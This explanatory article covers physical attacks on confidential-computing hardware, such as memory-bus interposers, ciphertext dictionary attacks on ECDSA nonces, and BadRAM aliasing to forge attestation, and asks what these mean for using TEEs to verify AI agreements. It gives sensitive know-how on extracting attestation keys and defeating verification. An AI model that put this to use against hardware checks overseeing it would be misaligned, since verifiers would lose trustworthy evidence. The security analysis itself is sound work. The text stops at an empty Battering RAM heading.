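# Physical attacks on trusted hardware: tapping the memory bus, extracting keys and the limits of locked data-centre cages

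## What does a secure processor promise, and to whom?

A secure processor is a chip that keeps chosen programs apart from everything else on the same machine, encrypts their memory, and can sign statements about the software it has loaded. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with these functions, and the industry calls their use confidential computing. Most of the demand comes from people who rent computers. A hospital that keeps patient records on a cloud company's server ordinarily has to trust that company, because whoever administers a server can read what is on it. With a secure processor, the hospital should need to trust only the firm that made the chip. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data, which used to go together.

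Researchers who design agreements on AI hope to use the same chips to check what a rival's data centre is doing. In 2025, however, other researchers published three attacks, Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which a person with access to the server places a device between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledges all three in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

### Inside the package and outside it

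A processor's cores keep the small amount of data they are working on in registers and caches on the same piece of silicon. Almost everything else is stored in memory modules, separate boards of memory chips that plug into the server. A set of wires called the memory bus carries data between the processor and these modules, and a memory controller inside the processor manages the transfers. A rented server usually also runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a whole computer. In a standard set-up the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

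A secure processor moves the trust boundary to the edge of the chip package, the sealed housing around the silicon. Data inside the package are unencrypted. The processor encrypts them with a key that only it can access before sending them to the memory modules, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), a study of Intel's current design by IBM researchers. The modules, the bus, the disks, the hypervisor and the operator's staff are all untrusted.

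The resulting protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the operator's own software cannot access. It combines isolation, memory encryption, measurement and attestation.

Isolation means that the hardware blocks access to protected memory. In Intel's TDX design, the memory controller keeps an extra bit for every 64 bytes of memory to record whether they are protected. Ordinary software that reads protected bytes gets zeros. If it writes to them, the next protected read finds the data marked as poisoned, and Intel's management software can shut down the virtual machine.

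The processor also encrypts memory to protect against someone who bypasses the memory controller and reads the modules directly. TDX uses the AES cipher with a 128-bit key, encrypts 64 bytes at a time and gives each virtual machine its own key. The encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key.

The processor measures the software it loads by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the input. Attestation is how it then proves to a distant party what it has loaded, using a signed statement called a quote. Without measurement and attestation, the first two parts would be worth little to a customer, since an operator could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim that the protections were on. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, therefore requires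 attestation in its definition of confidential computing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, quotes that definition.

One thing the customer does not get is availability. The operator can always switch the machine off.

### The path of one quote

Suppose a user wants to send confidential data to a virtual machine on a TDX server, in a data centre that the user has never seen. Cheng and colleagues trace what has to happen first:

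1. The hypervisor builds the virtual machine out of an initial set of memory pages. Intel's management software hashes these pages, block by block, into a measurement register, which closes when the build is complete.
2. The virtual machine starts and records what it loads next (operating system, start-up settings, applications) in further registers. Nobody can set these to a chosen value. Each entry replaces the old value with SHA-384(old value ‖ new entry), where SHA-384 is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Software that loads late can add to the record, but it has no practical way to remove the trace of what came before.
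3. The user sends a random number. The virtual machine passes it to the processor and gets back a report that contains the measurements, the versions of the processor's firmware and the random number. A keyed checksum protects the report, and the key to that checksum stays in the processor, so at this stage only the same machine can check it.
4. The virtual machine hands the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small program that Intel wrote and signed and that runs in a TEE of its own on the same server. The Quoting Enclave verifies the checksum and signs the report with the attestation key. The report is now a quote, and anyone can check it.

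A signature alone shows only that somebody holds a key. A chain of certificates gives the user reason to believe that the key belongs to a genuine Intel machine. The Quoting Enclave generates its own attestation key. A second Intel program on the server checks that the Quoting Enclave is genuine and certifies the attestation key with the Provisioning Certification Key, which the processor derives from keys particular to that platform. Intel certified that key when the operator registered the server. The quote carries both certificates, according to the survey *SoK* (2025), and the last of them leads to Intel's certificate authority. A user who has Intel's root certificate can therefore check the whole chain without knowing anything about the server beforehand.

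The user then checks that the random number is the one just sent (otherwise the operator could replay an old quote), that Intel has revoked none of the keys, that the firmware is up to date and that the measurements match the expected ones. If every check passes, the user releases the data. In practice the virtual machine also puts a hash of its public key into the report, which ties the encrypted connection to the TEE and stops the operator from forwarding the user's request to another, honest machine.

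AMD's chain is shorter because its certificate authority certifies the chip's attestation key directly. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of slides from AMD (Powell, 2022), shows the chip deriving this key from its firmware version numbers and a secret unique to the chip. A change in the reported firmware version therefore changes the key, and the user can tell from the certificate which version a report was signed under.

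A valid quote shows that a genuine chip launched software with a particular fingerprint. To judge whether that software is any good, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with that fingerprint, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to do both. A standard quote also contains no evidence of which building the server is in, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence about the machine's surroundings. All of this depends on the attestation key staying secret, because anyone who obtains a certified key can sign a report with whatever measurements they like.

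### Single programs, whole machines and GPUs

Intel's first widely used TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), dates from 2015 and protects single programs, or parts of programs, in areas called enclaves. Developers had to split their software into protected and unprotected parts, and early enclaves had little memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), which AMD has sold since 2021, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. These confidential virtual machines run largely unmodified software, which explains much of their commercial success. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call the move from enclaves on PC-type hardware to confidential virtual machines on server processors a pivotal shift that brought significant underlying changes.

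The trustworthiness of TDX still depends partly on the older SGX, because the Quoting Enclave that signs TDX quotes is an SGX enclave. Like any enclave, it keeps its code and data in encrypted memory.

AI models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), which exchange data with the main processor over a separate connection, PCIe. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) stress in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that GPU confidential computing also needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it. The virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in an unprotected buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

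The GPU has its own attestation. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture, and the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and the measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates leads to Nvidia's root. The attestation report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifying software compares with reference values from Nvidia.

But in the set-up that Gu and colleagues studied, that verifying software runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and so does the software that prepares the data, in clear text, before it reaches the GPU. They conclude that a compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, which means that a sound GPU doesn't help much if the processor beside it is leaking data.

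According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, but the B100, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypts both. The newer GPUs still depend on the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote party checking an Intel TDX quote and an Nvidia report together.

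### From cloud customers to rival states

The commercial case involves a user who owns the data, an operator who runs the hardware and a chip maker whom both have to trust. AI services often add a fourth party, the model developer, who wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret from both the operator and the user. The operator would like to be able to show customers that it can't see their data.

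In an agreement between states, the party whose computing is checked is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of large models. Each suspects the other of cheating and fears falling behind if it alone complies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that verifiable assurances would weaken this pressure to race. They distinguish three things a chip might help to prove: how much computation a training run used, what type of work it was, and more detailed facts, such as whether the training data contained material on weapons or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

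Inspectors could check any of this by examining the code, the data and the weights, but no state or company wants to give a rival that access, since the weights of a leading model may be the most valuable thing it owns. Attestation seems to let a verifier learn what ran without seeing the model or the data. The two sides agree on a program that does the permitted work and keeps the required log, the prover runs it in a TEE, and the verifier receives a quote.

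Purely mathematical methods could in principle do something similar, but Gloria Z estimates that zero-knowledge proofs, one such method, slow computation by several orders of magnitude. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, too immature for AI at scale. TEEs, by contrast, are already in commercial data centres, and AI companies are building private chat services on them. An auditor would check a quote much as a customer's app does.

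Even if every chip works as designed, a quote covers only one virtual machine, and the operator can start a second one on the same server without disclosing it. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a site with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverts 1% of that capacity, the hidden work reaches 10^24 operations, a threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 100 days. Verifiers would need other evidence about the site's total computing as well as attestation.

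### Three attackers

Whether the promise holds depends a good deal on who is trying to break it, and above all on what that person can reach.

The first attacker, who may be a hacker or the operator's own system administrator, works through software from anywhere in the world and has full control of the hypervisor. TEE designers mainly had this attacker in mind. In the slides, Powell assumes a cloud provider that may run a malicious hypervisor, start the wrong software or misconfigure the machine. The closest they come to covering a physical attack is a malicious device that reads memory through the server's normal channels. Researchers keep finding software attacks on TEEs, but chip makers can address many of them with updates.

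A dishonest data-centre employee can open the server, which a remote attacker can't do. But the employer wants the fraud stopped and can install locks and cameras, keep records of visits and call the police.

The owner of the building hires the guards, holds the keys to the cages, decides where the cameras point and may have had the servers for months before any verifier arrives. In a treaty, the owner may well be the prover, or a company that answers to the prover's government, and so has a reason to open the machine it promised to guard. Gloria Z adds that a state may also have leverage over the chip makers, as well as large intelligence services of its own. A cloud company that spies on its customers risks its business, whereas a state may regard cheating on a treaty as a matter of national security.

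Published accounts disagree on how far secure processors protect against anyone who can touch them. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide page by the research organisation RAND, repeats a vendor's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". Cheng and colleagues include bus probing among a TDX attacker's abilities, but add that TDX has no defence against a physical attacker who restores old contents of memory. Intel and AMD, which make the chips, claim the least. Intel treats attacks with an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module, as out of scope. AMD takes the same position for SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

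## How can encrypted memory give away a key?

An interposer on the memory bus captures only ciphertext from protected memory. The attacks of 2025 exploit the way the processor applies the cipher, AES, without breaking AES itself. Because the encryption is deterministic, an observer can tell when the same data return to the same place in memory. For some programs, including those that sign quotes, that is enough to work out a secret key.

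### Encrypting one block

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Under a given key it turns every possible block into some other, random-looking block, and only a holder of the key can reverse the step. If a processor simply applied AES to each block of memory, equal blocks would have equal ciphertexts wherever they were stored, and an observer could see at a glance which parts of memory held the same data. The processor therefore mixes the address into the calculation. Intel's chips use a mode called AES-XTS, which computes

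C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext and E_K1 is AES encryption under a key K1. The sign ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. T, the tweak, is a 128-bit number that the processor derives from the block's address with a second key, K2. Applying XOR twice with the same T restores the original value, so the processor can recover the plaintext by reversing the steps.

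AMD's version, XEX, uses the same formula. Its tweak depends on the physical address and a random seed that the machine generates at each boot (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, *Cipherfix*, 2022).

A toy version with four-bit blocks shows the effect. Suppose the tweak at some address is 0110 and the program stores 0000 there. The cipher's input is the XOR of the two, 0110. If the cipher turns that into 1011, the ciphertext is 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. At a second address, where the tweak is 0011, the same plaintext enters the cipher as 0011. If the cipher turns that into 0100, the ciphertext is 0100 ⊕ 0011 = 0111. An observer can't tell from 1101 and 0111 that the two addresses hold the same data. But the calculation is the same for every write, so whenever the program stores 0000 at the first address, the ciphertext there is 1101.

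*CIPHERH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the designers' practical reasons for accepting this. A processor has to fetch any block of memory without touching its neighbours, which rules out modes that chain each block to the one before. To make the ciphertext change with every write, the processor would have to keep a counter for each piece of memory, and the counters take up space and time. AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX, the version of SGX for large servers and Arm's equivalent design all use deterministic modes instead. The problem remains in current hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) treats the repeating ciphertexts as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

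### What an observer can tell

On a conference poster about TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues illustrate the repetition with a simple test. They write zeros to one address in protected memory, then ones, then zeros again, and record the ciphertext on the bus each time. The first and third ciphertexts are identical and the second is different. If the encryption never repeated, all three would look unrelated.

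According to *Zebrafix* (2025), the ciphertext at an address under AMD's SEV-SNP changes if and only if the plaintext changes. Two different plaintexts at that address can't share a ciphertext, because the processor couldn't tell which one to recover when decrypting.

The observer learns only whether two blocks of plaintext are equal, and only if their ciphertexts come from the same address and the same key. The comparison covers a whole 16-byte block, so if a secret bit shares its block with a counter that goes up at every write, the ciphertext changes every time and reveals nothing about the bit. A change also doesn't show the new value or how far it is from the old one, because altering a single bit of the plaintext scrambles the entire block. A random 16-byte value has about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, and its ciphertext doesn't narrow them down. This method can't read a patient's record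 that a program writes once and never touches again.

Programs also store many items that have only a few possible values, such as a yes-or-no flag or a digit. Repetition is much more damaging for these, and researchers distinguish two ways of using it.

In a collision attack, the observer compares successive ciphertexts at one address. As a simple example, Deng and colleagues describe a program that copies the first bit of a private key into a variable and later overwrites the variable with the second bit. The two bits are equal if the ciphertext stays the same and different if it changes.

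In a dictionary attack, the observer collects ciphertexts when the plaintext is known or easy to guess, then looks up later ciphertexts in that list. According to Intel, Wiretap built such a dictionary from the ciphertext of low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values, and TEE.fail extended the method to servers with newer memory. Intel's position that these attacks are out of scope is fair as a description of the cipher mode, because XTS keeps a block's contents secret but is not designed to hide that a block has returned to an earlier value.

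A dictionary becomes useless when the key changes or the data move to another address, and on AMD machines a restart also changes the tweaks. But the attacker only needs it to stay valid while a program produces a signature, which can take a fraction of a second.

### The one-time number behind a signature

Secure processors sign their attestation statements with elliptic-curve signatures, usually ECDSA. An elliptic curve here is a finite collection of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone agrees on a starting point G. Multiplying G by a number k means adding G to itself k times, which can be done quickly even when k is enormous. Nobody knows a practical way to recover k from the result, kG.

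The signer's private key is a number d, and the matching public key is the point dG. The multiples of G start to repeat after n steps, so the signer does all arithmetic on these numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. To sign a message whose hash is h, the signer

1. picks a random number k, to be used once and then thrown away;
2. computes the point kG and derives a number r from its first coordinate;
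3. computes s = (h + r·d)/k mod n.

The signature is the pair r and s. Anybody who receives it can read both numbers, can compute h from the message and can look up n in a published standard. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k, and as long as k stays secret the equation doesn't determine d. Someone who learns k can rearrange it:

d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

If n = 23, h = 10, r = 6 and s = 15, an observer who has discovered that k = 5 can calculate the private key, d. Multiplying s by k gives 75, and subtracting h leaves 65, which has remainder 19 on division by 23. Dividing by r, which is 6, means multiplying by 4 in arithmetic modulo 23, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. Then 19 × 4 = 76, which has remainder 7, so d = 7.

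The signing equation confirms that d = 7. With that value, h + r·d is 52, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 23. Dividing by 5 is then the same as multiplying by 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves remainder 1. The result, 6 × 14 = 84, leaves remainder 15, which matches s in the signature.

With n = 23, an attacker could try every k. A real n has about 256 bits, which gives roughly 10^77 candidates, far too many to try. But once k is known, the calculation is the same as in the example, and a computer finishes it almost instantly.

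Although k exists only during signing, leaking one k is as bad as leaking the private key d, which may stay in use for years. The signer works through a long computation with k piece by piece, and any intermediate values that leave the chip package are encrypted deterministically.

### Recognising the entries of a table

Software often speeds up the computation of kG by cutting k into short pieces. If each piece is four bits long, it represents a number from 0 to 15. The program first fills a table with the sixteen multiples of G from 0G to 15G. It then takes the entry for the first piece of k, multiplies it by sixteen and adds the entry for the second piece. It repeats the multiplication and addition for each remaining piece.

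Suppose k is 90, which is 5 × 16 + 10. The program looks up 5G, multiplies it by 16 to get 80G, then looks up 10G and adds it to get 90G. Anyone who saw the program use entry 5 and then entry 10 would know k. A 256-bit number has 64 four-bit pieces, so the program makes 64 selections from a table of 16 entries.

The table's entries are small multiples of a public point, so only the order in which the program uses them is secret. Chuang and colleagues describe a two-stage attack that recovers this order. They first build a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, then use the interposer to see the entry the program selects at each step and match it to the dictionary. Each match gives one piece of k. Once they have all of k, they can calculate the private key with the formula above. A single signing operation was enough to leak an Intel attestation key.

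The observer never decrypts anything in this process. A table entry is long (a point on a 256-bit curve has two 32-byte coordinates, so it fills at least four blocks), and someone who didn't know the program could never guess its contents from the ciphertext. But only sixteen entries are possible, and the observer needs just one block in which they all differ to tell them apart.

The attack can still work if the observer fails to recognise a few selections. Five unknown selections out of 64 leave 16^5 possible values, or about a million, and a computer can test each one by checking whether it produces the r in the signature. An observer with no dictionary, who could tell only which selections were equal to one another, would have at most 16! ways to assign sixteen labels to sixteen ciphertexts, about 2 × 10^13. That search is large but feasible, unlike a search through 10^77 possibilities.

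### Why constant-time code does not help

Cryptographers have known for decades that a program can leak secrets through its behaviour. If a signing program fetches entry 5 of a table directly, it accesses a particular address, and an attacker who shares the processor's caches may be able to detect which one. Running time can also leak secrets if a bit of the key determines which path the program takes.

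The standard defence is constant-time code, which *OBELIX* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) defines as code that executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret. For example, a constant-time table lookup can read all sixteen entries every time, use arithmetic to select the right one and copy it into a fixed working area. An attacker who watches the timing or the addresses then sees the same thing for every k.

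The value written to the working area still depends on k, but it is now written to the same address every time. Under deterministic encryption, an attacker can then compare the ciphertexts at that address, which is why Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues call constant-time implementations "particularly vulnerable".

The constant-time swap, a building block of many signing programs, shows how encrypted memory can give away a key. The program keeps two intermediate results and, for each bit of the secret, either exchanges them or leaves them alone. If it skipped the exchange whenever the bit was 0, the time saved would reveal the bit, so it always writes to both variables and writes the old values back when no exchange is due. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues print sample ciphertexts for one of the variables. The ciphertext is e4c80f2a before the swap. Afterwards it is unchanged if the secret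 bit is 0 and aa2f2a61 if the bit is 1, so an observer who sees the ciphertext before and after the swap can work out the bit.

Deng and colleagues turned this into a general test for two successive writes to the same address whose values depend on secrets. The pair is safe if the two values are always different or always equal, because the secrets then don't affect whether the ciphertext changes. Otherwise, it leaks. Writing one key bit, k1, and then another, k2, fails the test. Writing k1 and then k2 + 2 passes, since the second value is always at least 2 and the first is never more than 1.

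Their tool applied the test automatically to the signing and encryption code in three widely used libraries, OpenSSL, MbedTLS and WolfSSL. It flagged 236 points as vulnerable, and manual checks found that nine were false alarms. One real vulnerability was in OpenSSL's ECDSA code, which stores the latest bit of k in a variable and overwrites it with the next bit in each round. The ciphertexts show whether each pair of neighbouring bits is equal. This leaves an attacker with only two candidates for k, because the first bit then determines all the others.

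The tool doesn't establish whether an attacker could rebuild a full key from any given point, so the count is a better measure of how common the pattern is in careful code than of how many attacks would work. Perhaps more telling, the tool found new vulnerabilities in WolfSSL after its developers had already patched the library against this kind of leak. They then prepared another patch.

Programmers can protect a secret value by making sure it never looks the same twice in memory. A program can XOR the value with a new random mask before each write, place a changing number beside it in the same block, or store it at a different address each time. All three methods require a lot of bookkeeping, such as keeping track of the masks. Short masks also soon repeat. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues calculate that an 8-bit mask can be expected to recur within as few as 16 writes. The protection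 must also extend to every library that handles the secret, since a routine that merely copies memory can leak it just as the signing code can.

Such measures don't replace constant-time code either. According to the comparison in *OBELIX*, constant-time code stops timing leaks but not ciphertext leaks, and changing the ciphertext at each write does the reverse, so a program that signs data on a hostile machine needs both.

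### Earlier attacks on repeating encryption

The weakness is much older than confidential computing. In the 1990s Dallas Semiconductor sold a security microcontroller, the DS5002FP, that kept its program in ordinary memory chips outside the processor and encrypted the data and addresses on the bus. The industry considered it highly secure. In 1998 Markus Kuhn published an attack that defeated it with simple equipment.

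The DS5002FP encrypted each byte separately, using a secret key and the byte's address. A byte has only 256 possible values, so an attacker could try all of them at a given address. Kuhn fed the chip trial bytes in place of the real memory contents and watched how it reacted. From the reactions he worked out which encrypted bytes stood for which instructions, until he could make the chip run a short program of his own that output its protected memory unencrypted.

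His method was more active than the eavesdropping described above, but it also relied on the encryption at each address never changing and on there being few enough possible values to tabulate. Modern memory encryption uses blocks with 2^128 possible values, which is too many to tabulate. But if a program only ever stores a 0 or a 1 in a given block, an attacker has only two values to tabulate.

In 2021 the problem reappeared on AMD's servers, where an attacker didn't need to touch the machine. SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from altering a confidential virtual machine's memory, but at the time it let the hypervisor read the ciphertext. In *CIPHERLEAKS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this access to steal private keys from constant-time code in the then-latest version of OpenSSL.

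Their attack targeted the page of memory where the processor saves a confidential virtual machine's register contents whenever it stops running that machine. The processor encrypts the contents and always writes them to the same addresses. The hypervisor decides when to interrupt the virtual machine, so it could take a series of snapshots of the page and compare them. For ECDSA, the attackers needed to know only the ciphertexts of the values 0 and 1. For RSA, an older signature and encryption scheme, they needed those of the values 0 to 31, every number that five bits can express. According to *What is CIPHERLEAKs?*, a web page on the attack, they recovered ECDSA's one-time number and the RSA private key with 100% accuracy.

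AMD changed its firmware to protect the page with the saved registers, but this fix proved too narrow. Li, Wilke and colleagues argued in a follow-up study, *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, that any page of memory could leak in the same way, including pages where the operating system and ordinary programs keep their working data. Register contents could also still leak, because the operating system inside the virtual machine saves them in its own memory when it switches between tasks. AMD then recommended that developers change their code, which led to the search for leaks in cryptographic libraries.

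Intel's chips didn't have this problem, because they block software from reading protected memory at all. Their encryption was just as repetitive, though, and researchers warned of this before anyone had exploited it on TDX. In 2023, when TDX was not yet commercially available, Deng and colleagues wrote that other secure processors would be open to the same attack if the adversary could listen in on the memory bus. *CipherGuard* (2025) repeats the point for every design with deterministic encryption, whether the attacker gets the ciphertext through software or from the bus.

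AMD later added a feature called ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 server processors. It stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, which blocks the CipherLeaks attack. But the ciphertext still travels to the memory modules, and Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to capture it on the way and again extract signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code.

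## What have attacks on the memory bus achieved?

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers presented five attacks that target the memory of secure processors from outside the chip package. Membuster, WireTap and TEE.fail only record traffic on the memory bus. BadRAM and Battering RAM interfere with addresses so that an attacker's reads or writes reach memory the processor should have blocked.

Attacks on the memory bus have become much more serious. Membuster, the oldest, used a memory manufacturer's equipment to recover words from a document on a desktop PC. Five years later, TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to recover the key that certifies an up-to-date Intel server.

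### Membuster: secrets in the addresses

The memory bus carries addresses as well as data. Ordinary memory modules can't decrypt addresses, so a secure processor that uses them has to send addresses unencrypted. Several researchers had suspected that this could reveal secrets. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) seems to be the first paper to demonstrate it on a real machine, with an attack called Membuster.

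Membuster attacked a desktop Intel processor with the original version of SGX. Unlike today's servers, this processor could detect when someone restored old memory contents, because it kept a tree of version numbers with the top level inside the chip. This didn't stop Membuster, because the attack doesn't use the data in memory.

One target was Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice and Chrome. Hunspell loads a dictionary into a table and looks up each word of a document by following a short chain of entries. An attacker with the same dictionary can run the program in advance, note which addresses it reads for each word, and search for those patterns in a recording of the victim's memory bus.

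The researchers also attacked Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory for fast access. They imagined a mail server that uses it to index the words in people's emails. Memcached uses a hash of each word to choose its place in a table. An attacker who knows where the table starts can therefore work out the hash from the address and match it against hashes of common words computed beforehand. To find where the table starts, the attacker emails the victim a known word and sees which address the program reads.

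A recording contains only the reads and writes that reach the bus, and the processor handles many others in its caches. The team used their control of the operating system to crowd the sensitive data into a small part of the cache, where the entries kept pushing one another out, so more reads and writes reached the bus. They could also run other programs that competed for the same space.

Without these measures, they recovered 44% of a 10,000-word document of non-repeating words and 34% of the words in the Memcached queries. Crowding the cache raised the figures to 96% and 82%. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder, because each distinct word appears 15.5 times on average and most of the repeats never reached the bus. Recovery stayed at or below 21% until the team added the competing programs, which raised it to 85%, or 95% excluding very common words such as "the". Hunspell slowed down by at most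 36%. Memcached ran 8% faster with its cache crowded, so the owner of the data would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

These percentages are rough because the team ran each version of the attack only once. They had little time with the equipment, which belonged to SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer that took part in the research. The Hunspell scores are also generous, because the analysis produced a set of plausible readings and the team scored the one closest to the true document, which a real attacker couldn't identify. Before they started, they had also replaced any word that wasn't in the dictionary.

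Membuster recovered no keys. A recording of addresses is useless against constant-time signing code, so an attacker would have to record the data as well.

### WireTap: an attestation key from an older server

On desktop chips, SGX encrypted memory so that the ciphertext changed with every write. When Intel brought SGX to servers, it switched to deterministic encryption because it wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues call the switch a step back.

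In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) exploited the change to attack servers with 3rd-generation Intel Xeon processors, which use DDR4, the memory standard before DDR5. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can build the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers used it to slow down and record the bus traffic. They also flushed the processor's cache, so that data that might otherwise have stayed inside the chip was forced out to memory.

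The researchers then matched the recorded ciphertexts against a dictionary and recovered the machine's SGX attestation key from a single signing operation. Intel describes the interposer as passive, meaning it copies the traffic without changing it.

It is also much easier to tell whether this attack has succeeded. An attacker who recovers 85% of a document with Membuster doesn't know which words are wrong, but one who recovers a private key can confirm that it is correct by calculating the corresponding public key and comparing it with the one in the certificate.

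### TEE.fail: the certification key of a current server

WireTap attacked DDR4 servers, which were already an older generation. Current Intel servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to record. Some blockchain services that depend on TEEs had also dismissed physical attacks as requiring a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues wanted to know whether a hobbyist on a small budget could attack a current machine.

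Researchers built an interposer for DDR5 memory and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers, instruments that capture digital signals. The analysers weren't designed for this purpose, and the whole set-up cost less than $1,000.

The equipment could record only one of the several channels, or separate paths, that carry data between processor and memory. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will work, which with DDR5 means sixteen channels. If the placement of data had been left to chance, most of the interesting data would have travelled on the other fifteen.

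The researchers therefore worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the modules. They then modified the kernel, the core of the operating system, to place the data they wanted on the channel they could record. As in WireTap, they flushed the cache to force the data out of the chip. They also controlled the protected program closely enough to match each recording to a step in its execution.

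The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, the Intel program that certifies a server's attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX depend on it. It runs in deterministically encrypted memory like any other enclave on the server, and they extracted its Provisioning Certification Key. The machine had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation system assigns, so a remote verifier would have had no reason to reject it.

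The attestation key that WireTap recovered can sign quotes. The certification key is one step higher in the chain, and anyone who has it can certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign quotes on any computer. Restarting the server doesn't change the certification key, because the processor derives it from the same secrets in the chip each time.

Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from a blockchain service's enclave, without attacking Intel's own enclaves. Customers' keys would still leak even if Intel moved its signing programs somewhere safer.

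The researchers tested 5th-generation Xeon processors. Intel lists the 4th generation and the newer Xeon 6 as well among the platforms that TEE.fail concerns.

### Why Ciphertext Hiding does not reach the bus

TEE.fail also defeated Ciphertext Hiding, the AMD feature that stops a hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext. The feature only restricts reads that go through the processor, and an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the memory bus.

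The result is narrower than the one on Intel because Chuang and colleagues extracted OpenSSL signing keys belonging to software inside the virtual machine, not the key an AMD chip uses to sign its attestation reports. The experiment therefore didn't let them forge those reports.

Software keys can still matter a great deal. Users often identify a confidential virtual machine by the public key whose hash is in its report, so an operator who extracts the matching private key could use a genuine report to pose as that machine.

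### BadRAM: two addresses for one place in memory

Attacks that alter memory traffic rely on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical location. Suppose a memory module has eight locations, numbered 0 to 7, so an address needs three bits. An attacker changes the module's description so that it appears to have sixteen locations, and the processor starts using four-bit addresses. If the processor requests location 13, which is 1101 in binary, the module ignores the extra first bit and returns the contents of location 5, which is 101, so addresses 5 and 13 are aliases.

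A secure processor controls access by address. If address 5 belongs to a confidential virtual machine, the processor stops the hypervisor from writing to it. The processor treats address 13 as ordinary memory, though, so the hypervisor can use it to copy or overwrite what is stored at address 5.

The hypervisor still doesn't have the encryption key, so it can corrupt the protected data by overwriting them but can't insert a message of its own choosing. It can, however, save a ciphertext and put it back later, which is called replay. Suppose a program allows three attempts at a password and stores the number remaining. The attacker copies the ciphertext when the number is 3, uses up two attempts and restores the copy. The processor decrypts it normally, because it is a valid ciphertext for that address under that key, and the program allows three attempts again. This memory lacks freshness,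 the assurance that it returns the latest value written.

In *BadRAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues applied this to AMD's SEV-SNP. Every memory module has a small chip that holds a description of the module, including its size, and the processor reads this description at start-up. The researchers changed the description with about $10 of equipment. An attacker needs access to the module only once and leaves no extra device in the server. According to the talk abstract *When Memory Lies*, the method works with common DDR4 and DDR5 modules.

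BadRAM's memory alias was enough to break attestation on SEV-SNP. Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains that the attacker first collects the hash from a successful attestation. When altered software later produces a different hash, the attacker uses the alias to replace it with the saved one. The AMD chip then signs the false report with its real key, so the attacker doesn't have to steal one.

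BadRAM didn't break TDX or the server version of SGX. On both, trusted firmware looks for aliases when the machine starts, and extra information in memory marks which data are protected. AMD has since added its own start-up check to SEV-SNP.

Whether BadRAM is a physical attack is debatable. In an abstract for Black Hat Europe 2025, which cysecstream (2026) reposted, the researchers themselves call it "software-based". That label makes sense if the manufacturer has left the module's description unlocked, since an administrator could then change the description without opening the server.

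### Battering RAM: aliases that appear after start-up

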